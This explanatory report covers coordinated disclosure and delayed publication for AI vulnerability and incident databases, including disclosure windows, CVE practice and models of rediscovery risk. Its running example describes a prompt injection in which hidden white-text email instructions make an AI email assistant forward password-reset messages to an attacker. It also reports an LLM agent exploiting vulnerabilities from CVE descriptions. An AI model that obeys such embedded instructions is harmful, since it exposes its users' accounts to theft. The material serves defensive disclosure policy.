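# Coordinated disclosure and delayed publication in public AI vulnerability and incident databases

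## What do AI vulnerability and incident databases record, and why might they hold something back?

Public AI vulnerability databases list weaknesses that an attacker could use, and public AI incident databases list events in which an AI system contributed to harm or a near miss. Anyone can read these records, so a warning to a product's users also reaches people who want to attack them. Software security has faced this problem for decades and usually handles it through coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a weakness tells the software's maker first, and tells the public only after a repair or an agreed deadline. It is much less settled how well this approach suits AI systems.

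### One weakness, three kinds of event

In a hypothetical case, a company sells an AI assistant that reads its customers' incoming email, summarises it, searches the mailbox on request and sends replies without asking for approval. In March a researcher discovers that the assistant does not distinguish the customer's requests from text in the emails it reads. An outsider can therefore email a customer an instruction to find all password-reset messages and forward them to an outside address. If the instruction is in white text on a white background, the customer sees a blank line, but the assistant still carries it out.

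This is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the standard public list of software vulnerabilities, define one as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The attacker reads something private (confidentiality, as here), alters something (integrity) or knocks the product out of service (availability).

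"Flaw" is a broader term than "vulnerability". In *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared reporting form, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use it for any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone means harm. For example, an assistant that kept filing messages in imperfect English as junk would have a flaw, even with no attacker involved. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that many serious reports of bias in AI models may not meet the accepted definition of a vulnerability.

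The email with the white text is an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. When the researcher sends it only to a test mailbox to show that the method works, it is a proof of concept. A patch removes the weakness. For example, the company might ship a new version in which text from an incoming message can never trigger an outgoing one. A mitigation only lowers the risk. A customer could switch off automatic sending and approve each reply by hand. Such an email could still manipulate the assistant, but it would be harder to use the assistant to steal from anyone.

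In March there is only a vulnerability report. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that volunteers and a small editorial staff maintain, uses the term "issue" for a possible harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has detected. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, generally treat a vulnerability report as an issue and presume that a proof of concept is not an incident.

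In May, an attacker who has discovered the same trick sends the email to the bookkeeper of a small firm. The assistant gathers the reset messages and prepares to forward them, but a colleague happens to see the screen and pulls the network cable. Nobody loses anything, but the attack has now happened outside the laboratory. Atherton and McGregor call an event near harm if it involved a real target and could readily have ended in harm, but something outside the system stopped it. If the assistant's own filter had stopped the email, the event would usually not count, because a built-in safeguard would have worked as intended.

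In June the attacker tries the same weakness, unchanged since March, on a second firm. No colleague is watching, the messages go out, and by evening the attacker controls the firm's bank login. This is an incident by any definition, and the AI Incident Database would also count what happened in May.

### What a vulnerability database is for

A vulnerability database lets people be sure they are discussing the same weakness. The main model is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which dates from 1999. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the MITRE corporation maintains it with sponsorship from the US Department of Homeland Security. Software companies, open-source projects, national response teams and other authorised bodies assign each vulnerability a CVE identifier. There were more than 400 such bodies in 40 countries when the CVE Program marked its 25th anniversary. Each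 record must identify at least one affected product and the type or cause of the weakness, and it should list the versions that contain a fix. A security team can then check the identifier against the software it runs, and neither the record nor the check requires a working exploit.

The US National Vulnerability Database, run by the standards agency NIST, takes CVE records and adds a severity score, a category of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products. NIST aimed to do this for every record until April 2026, after submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. It now gives priority to vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use and to those in federal or critical software (NIST, 2026). The whole CVE list held 141,076 entries in 2020, after two decades. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in mid-November that disclosures for 2026 alone had passed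 100,000.

CVE's numbering bodies may not refuse a vulnerability merely because the technology is artificial intelligence, so one in the email assistant would be eligible. CVE is a list of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, so a body that assigns a number must later reject that number if neither it nor anyone else publishes the vulnerability. However, the CVE Program requires no particular policy on when the details are published or how many are included.

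### What an incident database is for

Incident databases come from a different tradition, aviation safety. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, the founding paper of the AI Incident Database, McGregor (2020) explains the aviation terms with a small cockpit fire. The fire is an incident if the crew puts it out at once and an accident if it burns someone first. Aviation authorities record both, because a near miss often exposes the same fault as a disaster, with far less harm. McGregor links this practice to a fall in deaths per passenger mile, which by 2020 were 81 times lower than in 1970. That fall reflects everything airlines, manufacturers and regulators did in those decades, so it doesn't show how much the databases contributed.

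The AI version is also meant to preserve a record of past incidents. Its editors gather press articles, court filings and other public documents about an event under one number. At launch, the entry on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes held 18 reports. McGregor intends the database for people about to build or buy an AI system. In one example, a risk officer at a social network preparing to launch automatic translation searches the database and finds the case of a man whom police arrested after his "good morning" post was translated as "attack them". The officer cannot make translation perfect, but can make sure that the product labels machine translations.

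Such a collection cannot show how often incidents happen. Atherton and McGregor warn that it reflects what journalists and courts happened to notice. Voluntary reports in aviation have the same limit. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA tells users of its Aviation Safety Reporting System that the reports cannot establish how often something happens. The system is also a useful precedent for confidentiality. Turri and Dzombak (2022) describe it as a store of over a million confidential reports from pilots, mechanics and flight attendants. Aviation is the standard example of openness about failure, yet it gets much of its information by promising to protect the people who supply it.

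Privacy is therefore one reason for an incident database to hold something back, and editors commonly leave out the names of victims who are not public figures. Security is the other reason, and it is easier to overlook because incident records rest mostly on public sources. A useful record still explains how the harm came about. If an editor describes the June theft, including the white text, while the company is still working on its patch, the record is in effect a vulnerability report.

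### Who reads a record, and what each reader gains

Suppose a database publishes a complete record of the email assistant's flaw, titled "Email assistant forwards private messages on outsiders' instructions". The record lists the product's name and versions, the mechanism (the assistant treats text in incoming mail as commands), the exploit (the exact email) and the fix (install the new version, or switch off automatic sending until then). How useful each part is depends heavily on who is reading.

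| Reader | Title | Affected product | Mechanism | Exploit | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A first warning, if the finder has not been in touch | The versions to repair | The place in the design where the fault lies | A test of whether the repair works | For makers of similar products, a repair to copy |
| User | A reason to read on | Whether their own installation is at risk | Which settings and habits to change | Very little, unless they have a security team | Protection |
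| Researcher | A case to count and compare | Related products to examine | A hypothesis to try on other assistants | A way to confirm the finding | A repair to probe for gaps |
| Regulator | A sign of a new kind of harm | The company to question | Evidence on whether the company should have foreseen it | Little, beyond proof that the danger is real | How quickly the company acted |
| Attacker | The idea | The people to target | Most of what a new attack requires | A ready-made attack | A hint at the weakness, and a list of versions that still have it |

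The exploit is the easiest part to leave out, because an attacker gains the most from it, an ordinary user gains almost nothing, and a developer or another researcher who needs it can get it privately. The title and product name are the hardest to leave out, since users can't act if they don't know the product is affected.

People disagree about whether to publish how an attack works. A firm that must keep using the email assistant until a patch arrives needs some idea of this to block the attack. In ordinary software, turning a rough idea of where a weakness lies into code that exploits it often takes a good deal of skilled work, so a database can describe the weakness roughly and withhold the code. But anyone who has read that the email assistant follows instructions in incoming mail, and who can write an email, has most of what they need to attack it.

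Even a patch can reveal the weakness it fixes, because an attacker can compare the old version with the new one and work backwards from the changes. Customers who have not yet updated are then worse off than before the patch came out, although that does not mean the company was wrong to release it.

### Three policies

Immediate full disclosure means publishing everything at once, including the exploit, sometimes without telling the developer first. *Disclosure Choices*, guidance from CERT/CC, a long-standing coordinator of vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, explains why some people favour it. Customers learn the full extent of the problem and can defend themselves and press the company for a repair. Other researchers can check the claim, which a vaguer report may not allow. Some open-source projects handle their own security problems publicly for similar reasons, so that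 more people review the proposed repair. In the email assistant example, the researcher would post the white-text email in March. A careful customer would switch off automatic sending the same afternoon. The bookkeeper, who does not follow security news, would leave it on, and the attacker could copy the published email without having to discover the flaw.

Permanent secrecy is the opposite approach, based on the hope that nobody will exploit a weakness if nobody hears of it. Companies also like it because it spares them bad press. A milder form is to tell customers privately, which can work if the company can reach all of them but is hopeless for software that anyone can download. CERT/CC observes that evidence on how secrecy turns out is hard to find because the cases are hidden. This makes it hard to show either that secrecy works or that it fails, so claims that it has worked so far deserve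 caution.

Secrecy also makes fixes less effective. A company can patch a weakness without mentioning it in the release notes, which is called a silent fix, and customers who see no urgent reason to update often put it off. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, advises companies against silent fixes and blanket non-disclosure agreements partly for this reason.

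The aim of coordinated disclosure is to have a fix ready by the time the public learns of a problem. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes a process in which the finder informs the developer and proposes a timetable, and the two negotiate, sometimes through a third party. The older term "responsible disclosure" usually means that the finder sets the timetable and the developer has to meet it. Those who know about the problem keep it quiet until the agreed date, a period called the embargo. How much to publish after that is a separate decision. CERT/CC uses "limited disclosure" for a notice that omits the proof of concept or other technical details but gives users enough information to protect themselves.

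Delaying publication leaves customers exposed to a risk they don't know about. The delay is reasonable if the developer uses the time to repair the weakness and nobody else finds it first. CISA and its partners warn that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may discover the same weakness on their own, as one had by May in the example. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm then reports the event to an incident database while the researcher and the company are still keeping quiet. The editor may not know about their agreement. The event belongs in the database, but an accurate account would reveal the mechanism before there is a patch.

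## How does coordinated disclosure of software vulnerabilities work?

The researcher and the company in the email assistant example have agreed to keep the flaw secret until a patch is ready. Such agreements came out of a long dispute between researchers and software companies. CERT/CC opened in 1988, and in its early years it usually withheld a warning until the company had a patch, so companies had little reason to hurry. Frustrated researchers turned to Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993, and posted full details of flaws there, often with a working exploit. Companies that had ignored private reports then fixed the flaws, but their customers were unprotected until the patches were ready.

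In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still not publish exploits. The policy was a compromise because a company could no longer prevent publication by doing nothing, but an attacker who read the notice still had to build the attack.

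CERT/CC still waits 45 days before publishing a vulnerability. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives reasons against a longer wait and a shorter one. If no trusted body publishes, people who find vulnerabilities often feel they have to go public themselves to force a repair, so the wait should not be longer. A shorter wait would be a problem because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, and announcing a vulnerability that nobody is exploiting may not serve public safety.

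Two international standards describe the developer's role. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports from outsiders and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and fixing vulnerabilities internally. The usual handbook for everyone else is CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. It reduces the practice to two questions, what to do with the information and who else to tell, which each person who knows about a vulnerability keeps asking until neither has a new answer.

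### From discovery to publication

After discovering a weakness, the finder checks that it is real and reproducible. A good report explains what an attacker could achieve, which versions are affected and how to trigger the problem. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers weaknesses that OpenAI finds in other people's software, also requires a security engineer to check any machine-generated report before it is sent. Only the finder can cause a delay at this stage, and nobody else can object because nobody else knows about the weakness.

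The finder then sends the private report to the developer's security address or through a private form, never to a public bug tracker. The developer should acknowledge it, as OpenAI aims to do with reports about its own products. Many reports get no answer because the address no longer works or the message reached someone in sales. In that case, the finder can warn the developer and then publish, or ask a coordinator for help.

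CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how CERT/CC handles a vulnerability report. CERT/CC analyses the report, tries to verify it and decides whether to take the case. If it does, it contacts the developer and plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt at contact, so a developer cannot delay publication by not replying. If it declines, the finder is left to deal with the developer alone.

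During validation, the developer checks the report, and many disagreements start here. The maker of the email assistant might reply that an assistant is supposed to follow instructions in text, or accept the report but rate the problem as minor. The researcher can respond with a proof of concept or ask a coordinator for a second opinion. If the disagreement continues, CERT/CC publishes the developer's statement along with its own assessment.

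A volunteer maintainer may first struggle to know whether to trust the stranger who sent a report. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), written for people in this position, opens with reassurance ("A report is not a breach") and then explains how to validate the report, assess it and decide what to do.

Fixing the vulnerability usually takes longest. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had sent 680 open-source projects reports of 5,087 vulnerabilities that its Claude models had helped to find. It knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Many of the reports were recent, so the unpatched share is not a failure rate, but volunteers are clearly receiving reports much faster than they can repair the code. When a repair is slow, the finder can supply a draft patch, extend the deadline or let it run out.

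The vulnerability also needs a CVE identifier at some point. If the developer is authorized to assign identifiers, CERT/CC prefers to let it do so for its own products. CERT/CC assigns the identifier itself when no affected developer can, when one declines to, or when several developers are affected and deciding which of them should do it would delay the case. A developer therefore can't keep a vulnerability off the CVE list by refusing to assign an identifier.

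The advisory is the public notice that lists the affected versions and the steps users should take. Ideally the developer publishes it on the same day as the patch. If the developer won't publish one, the finder or the coordinator can do so when the deadline passes. In CERT/CC's sequence for its cases, the CVE record follows publication and the National Vulnerability Database entry comes last.

Technical details, including any proof of concept, come out with the advisory or later. By this stage, any delay is usually due to users who haven't installed the patch. The finder can't hurry them and can only choose how long to wait before publishing the details.

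### How long the finder waits

The disclosure window, the maximum time between the private report and publication, gives the finder leverage. Two of the best-known windows changed within three days of each other in November 2026. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains the new rule at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software. The other window is in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

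| | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure window | 45 days | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | 90 days for reports made before 1 January 2027; after that, 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 for the rest |
| If the developer needs longer | Negotiable, above all where the fix means changing a standard or the core of an operating system | No extension, apart from rare exceptions | 14 more days on request if a fix is making progress |
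| If attackers already use the vulnerability | Sooner, with no set number of days | 7 days | 7 days, and 7 more if the developer is working on a fix |
| Full detail after a patch | No set waiting period | On the original date, whenever the patch came out | 45 days after the patch under the old rule, 30 under the new one |

Until 13 November, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave developers up to 90 days to produce a patch and then gave users 30 days to install it before the details were published. If the patch came on day 47, the details came out on day 77. Under the new rule, they come out on day 90 regardless of when the patch is released. The first stage of the reform therefore keeps the details secret for longer when a developer is quick, unless the developer asks for earlier publication, which Project Zero allows. When a developer is slow, users have less time to install the patch. If it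 comes out on day 83, they now have a week instead of 30 days.

Silvanovich justifies dropping the extra 30 days by arguing that attackers with AI tools can work out a vulnerability from its patch almost immediately. If so, the wait protects hardly anyone and creates a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero also can't keep negotiating with each developer over whether a bug counts as fixed, because it now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. It will still track fixes, but they no longer affect the disclosure date.

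The developers that Project Zero consulted worried that suddenly cutting the deadline to 30 days would expose unfixed vulnerabilities to attackers. They also worried that staff might fix Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones that came without a deadline, and that companies with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero therefore chose a gradual reduction. It has also made rare exceptions, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor hardware, and intends to keep that option.

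OpenAI, by contrast, commits to no fixed window. Under its 2025 policy, it usually publishes only with the developer's consent. It may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of attacks, the developer is unreachable or has not acted diligently, the law requires publication, or publishing is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public. This helps a volunteer who needs four months for a difficult repair, but it also sets no deadline for a developer who prefers to do nothing, which is the problem CERT/CC set out to solve in 2000.

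### Anthropic's change of November 2026

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, applies to vulnerabilities that Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027. It shortens the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities and to 45 for all others. If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is available, Anthropic will wait 30 days before releasing full technical details, down from 45. The seven-day window for vulnerabilities under active attack does not change, and reports already in progress on 1 January keep their old deadlines.

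Suppose the researcher in the email assistant example followed these rules and reported the weakness, which is clearly severe, on 10 March 2027. If the company did not reply, the researcher would turn to a coordinator on 25 March. If there was still no patch, the vulnerability would become public on 9 April, or on 23 April if the company was making progress and asked for more time. Under the old rule, it would have become public on 8 June. The bookkeeper's firm would have had a warning before the attack in May, but publication would also have revealed the trick to attackers who had not yet thought of it, and there would still have been no patch to install.

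If the company released a patch on 30 March, users could learn of the problem that day, and the full details would follow on 29 April.

Anthropic argues that AI has overturned two assumptions behind the 90-day norm. The first was that a second party was unlikely to find the same bug independently. Anthropic now sees this happen more often as models improve, although its announcement gives no figures. The second was that repairs moved at human speed, whereas models can now help write them. This second point fits less well with Anthropic's own record of one known patch for every eight reports. A model can draft a repair in minutes, but a maintainer still has to check that it works and breaks nothing else.

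Anthropic's exceptions cover some of the slow cases. It will agree to a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical specification. If many projects share the same kind of mistake, it aims to give every maintainer what they need to respond before it publishes. It generally accepts a maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is, which can mean 45 days instead of 30. The new timetable doesn't apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed. Anthropic also promises to send a draft patch or mitigation where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project many reports.

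A deadline pressures developers only if they expect the finder to keep to it. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day limit unpublished and that 168 more would reach it within a month. Anthropic acknowledged in November that some high- and critical-severity reports were overdue. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days, after which it intends to publish the reports on its public dashboard.

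Project Zero and Anthropic agree that 90 days is too long, but they disagree about whether the deadline should depend on severity. Anthropic gives the most dangerous vulnerabilities the shortest window. Silvanovich argues, in effect, that severity is a poor basis for a deadline because it determines how much damage an attack does and doesn't affect whether an attacker will find the weakness. Both points are true, but if two bugs are equally likely to leak, it makes sense to repair the worse one first. That favours Anthropic's rule, as long as developers can work that fast.

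### When many developers share a flaw

Most software contains components somebody else wrote. A weakness in one popular library for opening image files could affect hundreds of products. The finder normally tells the library's maintainers first, because everyone else will build on their fix. Organisations that must adapt the fix hear next, for instance because their customers still run an older version. CERT/CC gives advance notice to anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution. These can include outside experts and operators of critical infrastructure it believes to be at risk, and often include companies whose products turn out not to have the weakness.

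AI developers do not routinely pass reports on in this way. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of an AI flaw report do not share it with other affected groups by default, so the finder has to contact each developer separately.

Each added recipient can protect more users but can also leak the secret. Suppose every recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for ten recipients, 39% for fifty and 63% for a hundred. Real recipients vary, and one careless recipient can add more risk than twenty careful ones, but long lists are risky even if everyone on them is fairly reliable.

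A patch can also reveal a vulnerability that everyone has kept secret. If one company releases its patch a week early, an attacker can study it and then attack the other companies' customers, so participants try to agree on a single date. This is a particular problem for open-source projects, which often prepare fixes in public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working exploits. Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, published by the software company Red Hat, that AI's speed is no reason to abandon a process that depends on people and trust.

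When a case involves dozens of participants, even keeping track of its status is hard. Allen Householder of CERT/CC proposed a formal protocol for this in *Designing Vultron* (2022). Vultron defines a common set of states and messages that would let different organisations' tracking systems follow the same case.

The first is how each participant is handling the report. A participant may have received it, judged it valid or invalid, accepted or deferred work on it, or closed it. One company may have closed the report while another is still deciding whether it is valid.

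The second is the embargo, which may not exist yet, or may be proposed, active, under revision or over. All participants share the same embargo, so any change to its date applies to all of them.

The third is the state of the vulnerability, which Householder describes with six yes-or-no facts:

- the developer knows about it
- a fix is ready
- users have the fix
- the public knows about it
- an exploit is public
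- someone has observed attacks

Only 32 of the 64 combinations of these six facts are possible. A developer cannot have a fix ready for a problem it doesn't know about, and users cannot install a fix that doesn't exist, so the first three facts allow only four combinations. The last three can combine in all eight ways. In a case with several developers, the first three facts can differ from one developer to another, while the last three are the same for everyone.

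In the email assistant example, the company knows about the vulnerability in May, but there is no fix. The public doesn't know about it and no exploit is public, but attacks have begun. In Vultron, public knowledge, a public exploit and observed attacks are each a reason to end an embargo, because secrecy is no longer keeping the vulnerability from the people it was meant to exclude. The researcher and the company can act on this only if somebody tells them about the attack, and the bookkeeper's firm may not know that they exist.

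### OpenAI's five-stage plan

A case involving PHP tested these ideas on a very large scale in October 2026. PHP is an open-source programming language that, by some estimates, runs more than 70% of all websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how the security firm Calif used the GPT-5.6 Sol model to find a critical flaw in PHP, while another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported the same flaw and a second one. PHP's maintainers led the repair. OpenAI, Wiz, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and others spent two months helping them and preparing protections for the day of disclosure.

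OpenAI turned the experience into a proposed procedure for flaws that affect many products at once. As Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes it, the plan has five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess its impact, and build and test a fix. They also set frontier AI models to work on the patch, looking for ways around it and for similar flaws nearby.
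2. Organisations that need a head start get one. A distributor may adapt the fix to an older release, a hosting company may test a mitigation, and a security company may write firewall rules that block the attack before it reaches a website.
3. Governments come in. For PHP, OpenAI and its partners brought in CISA, two White House bodies (the Super Intelligence Force and the Office of the National Cyber Director) and partners in other countries.
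4. Once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and keep helping while operators install it.

An organisation's claim to early access depends on its role in protecting others, the time it needs to act and its ability to keep sensitive information safe. Comparable organisations should face the same criteria, and the maintainers have the final say. Each participant gets only what its job requires, such as a list of traces to look for in network logs or a working proof of concept. The group reconsiders the disclosure date if attacks begin, details leak, a public patch reveals the flaw or a stalled repair is raising the risk to users.

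The plan has no standard disclosure window. According to Zorz, OpenAI is asking maintainers, researchers and operators how long such windows should be and how to weigh the benefit of notifying many parties early against the risk of a leak. It is also asking how to repair old versions that no longer receive security updates, and whether governments or operators should ever use a vulnerability to patch systems they are responsible for but have lost administrative access to.

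The participants planned to keep the PHP flaws secret until they could release the patches and the news together. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the process broke down at the last moment. On 21 October, companies around the world rushed to install the patches. Many site owners had already taken their websites offline as a precaution, which they could do without knowing how the attack worked.

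## Does delaying publication reduce harm?

The researcher who found the email assistant's flaw in March has to decide whether to wait for a patch before publishing. Waiting reduces the risk that attackers will exploit the flaw after reading about it, but increases the risk that one will find it while it is still secret.

### A model of the trade-off

Suppose an attacker has the same small chance of discovering the flaw each day it stays secret, called the rediscovery rate, *r*. The chance that an attacker finds it within *T* days is then 1 − e^(−rT). The table shows this chance for two invented rates, along with the average number of days an attacker would know about the flaw before publication, which is T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r. That average counts cases in which no attacker finds the flaw as zero days.

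| Rediscovery rate | Wait | Chance that an attacker finds it first | Average days in an attacker's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 per day | 30 days | 6% | 0.9 |
| 0.002 per day | 90 days | 16% | 7.6 |
| 0.02 per day | 30 days | 45% | 7.4 |
| 0.02 per day | 90 days | 83% | 48.3 |

The exposure in the last column grows faster than the wait, because a longer delay gives an attacker both more chances to find the flaw and more time to use it. At the lower rate, tripling the wait multiplies the exposure by more than eight. If rediscovery became ten times as likely, a 30-day wait would be about as dangerous as a 90-day wait used to be, which is why someone might shorten a disclosure window, as Anthropic has done.

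Now suppose the company will have a patch on day 60, and half of its customers would switch off automatic sending if they read about the flaw. An exposed day is a day on which an attacker knows about the flaw and every customer is vulnerable. If only half of them are vulnerable, it counts as half an exposed day. Publishing on day 30 leaves half the customers vulnerable for another 30 days, which adds 15 exposed days to the ones before publication.

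| Rediscovery rate | Exposed days if the researcher publishes on day 30 | Exposed days if the researcher waits for the patch on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 per day | 15.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.02 per day | 22.4 | 25.1 |

At the lower rate, waiting for the patch is much better. At the higher rate, publishing early is slightly better, because an attacker probably has the flaw already. The result depends as much on customers as on attackers. At the higher rate, publishing on day 30 is better if more than 41% of customers would act on the warning, while at the lower rate the threshold is 91%.

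If the company has closed down or refuses to act, no fix will arrive on day 60. Another day of secrecy helps only if the chance that an attacker already has the flaw is smaller than the share of customers who would stay vulnerable after a warning. If half the customers would act on a warning, secrecy stops helping after 347 days at the lower rate and after 35 days at the higher one. So the lack of a fix is not a reason to publish immediately, but secrecy can't continue indefinitely. This case matters for AI databases because some AI flaws cannot be patched. If customers could do nothing to protect themselves, publication would never reduce harm in the model, but they can usually stop using the product.

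The model leaves out a good deal:

- The second finder may be another researcher who reports the flaw, in which case nobody comes to harm.
- A single attacker with a secret may do much less damage than the crowd that arrives after publication.
- Publication may hurry the company, so the patch date is not really fixed.
- A warning lets customers check whether someone has already attacked them.
- The rediscovery rate differs between flaws and changes over time.

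Two studies estimated rediscovery rates before AI tools could do much of the work of finding vulnerabilities. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits and estimated that outsiders found 5.7% of the underlying vulnerabilities within a year, a rate of about 0.00016 per day. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) searched bug records for duplicate discoveries and found that 20% of Android vulnerabilities had a second finder within 90 days, a rate of about 0.0025 per day. The estimates differ by a factor of 15, partly because RAND's collection consisted of flaws that had stayed useful, meaning other people had not found them.

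The Android figures also show that the rate of rediscovery falls over time. At 120 days, a little over 21% of flaws had a second finder, compared with the roughly 26% that a constant rate would have given. The flaws that are easy to rediscover seem to be found again early, and the rest can stay hidden for a long time. A finder who has waited three months without hearing of a duplicate therefore has some reason to think the flaw is hard to rediscover, although an attacker who finds it has no reason to tell anyone.

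### What economists have found

In the model above, the patch arrives on day 60 whatever the researcher does. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008), the company chooses the patch date after a public-minded body such as CERT/CC sets a protected period, during which that body keeps the flaw secret. The company pays for the repair while its customers bear much of the losses from attacks, so it typically takes longer than is best for society. The public body can get the company to patch sooner by shortening the protected period, and sometimes the patch then comes out on the day of disclosure.

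This supports a deadline, but it doesn't give a number of days that would suit every flaw. In one extension of the model, Arora, Telang and Xu show that a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch, although companies often ask for more time on the grounds that a rushed patch will be a bad one. In another, the public body should disclose sooner if some customers have a workaround, such as switching off automatic sending. Disclosing sooner can still raise the total cost to society, because it helps customers who can protect themselves but exposes the rest.

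Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) tested whether disclosure speeds up repairs. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, they used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which hosted Bugtraq, to compare patch times for public and still-secret vulnerabilities. Disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment. Open-source developers released patches faster than closed-source developers, and developers in general responded faster to severe vulnerabilities.

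Suppose that publishing on day 30 shortens the remaining wait for the email assistant's patch from 30 days to 12. At the lower rediscovery rate, early publication then results in 6.9 exposed days, which is still worse than the 3.5 from waiting. At the higher rate, it results in 13.4 exposed days, compared with 25.1 from waiting, so the faster patch turns early publication's narrow advantage into a large one.

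The effect may be weaker now than the data suggest. People choose when to publish, and some may publish because they know a patch is close, which would make disclosure look more effective than it is. The data also come from a time when the main obstacle was often a company that didn't care. Pressure works on a company with engineers to spare, but it is much less effective on the many volunteers who now have a queue of AI-found reports.

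Whether delay reduces harm also depends on what attackers do after publication. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase With Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) compared attacks on vulnerabilities that were secret, public without a patch, or public with one. On average, those with a patch attracted the most attacks. When a patch revealed a vulnerability that nobody had published before, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. When the vulnerability was already public, the patch reduced attacks at first. A patch therefore seems to give attackers much of the information an advisory would, which would limit how much a database can reduce the danger by controlling the text of a record.

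*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) found a much larger change, with attacks increasing by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. The researchers searched data from 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited known vulnerabilities, and found 18 cases in which the files had appeared before the vulnerability was public. In those cases, however, secrecy had left victims exposed to attacks for 312 days on average. The researchers could count only attacks that left files which antivirus companies later recognised, so they probably missed others.

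The argument that a rediscovered flaw might as well be public has a serious weakness, because the model counts a day when one secret attacker knows about the flaw as heavily as a day when everybody does. If the secret attacker instead does a tenth of the damage, then at the higher rediscovery rate, waiting for the patch results in 2.5 exposed days, compared with 15.7 for publishing on day 30. Whether early publication helps depends at least as much on how widely a secret attacker would use the flaw as on how likely such an attacker is to exist.

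A spy who wants one ministry's mail has good reason to use a secret flaw sparingly, but a criminal may not. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that in May 2026 Google identified what it believes was the first exploit attackers developed with AI for an unknown vulnerability. The criminal who built it planned to attack many targets at once, and Google stopped the operation before it began. If flaws become easier to find and this brings more attackers of this kind, the damage done before a flaw is published will come closer to the damage done afterward.

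*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar conclusion using a game between software companies, their users and a hacker. A company discloses a vulnerability by releasing an update, and each user decides whether the update is worth the trouble of installing. Disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown vulnerabilities with little effort. If searching is hard, an update reveals a vulnerability that the hacker would otherwise have had to work to find, and some users will not have installed the update. AI makes searching easier, which strengthens the case for disclosure in this model.

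### What a database entry adds for an attacker

A record is dangerous to the extent that an attacker can do more with it than without it. Fang, Bindu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. A one-day vulnerability is one that is public but that some users have not patched. They tested an agent built on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, on 15 such vulnerabilities and gave it tools for browsing the web, running commands and writing code. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when it had the CVE description and one (7%) when it did not. Every other model they tried, and two standard security scanners, exploited none.

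A few sentences of public text turned almost complete failure into almost complete success. For a short time, this looked like strong evidence that descriptions alone were dangerous. Fang and colleagues kept their own prompt private at OpenAI's request.

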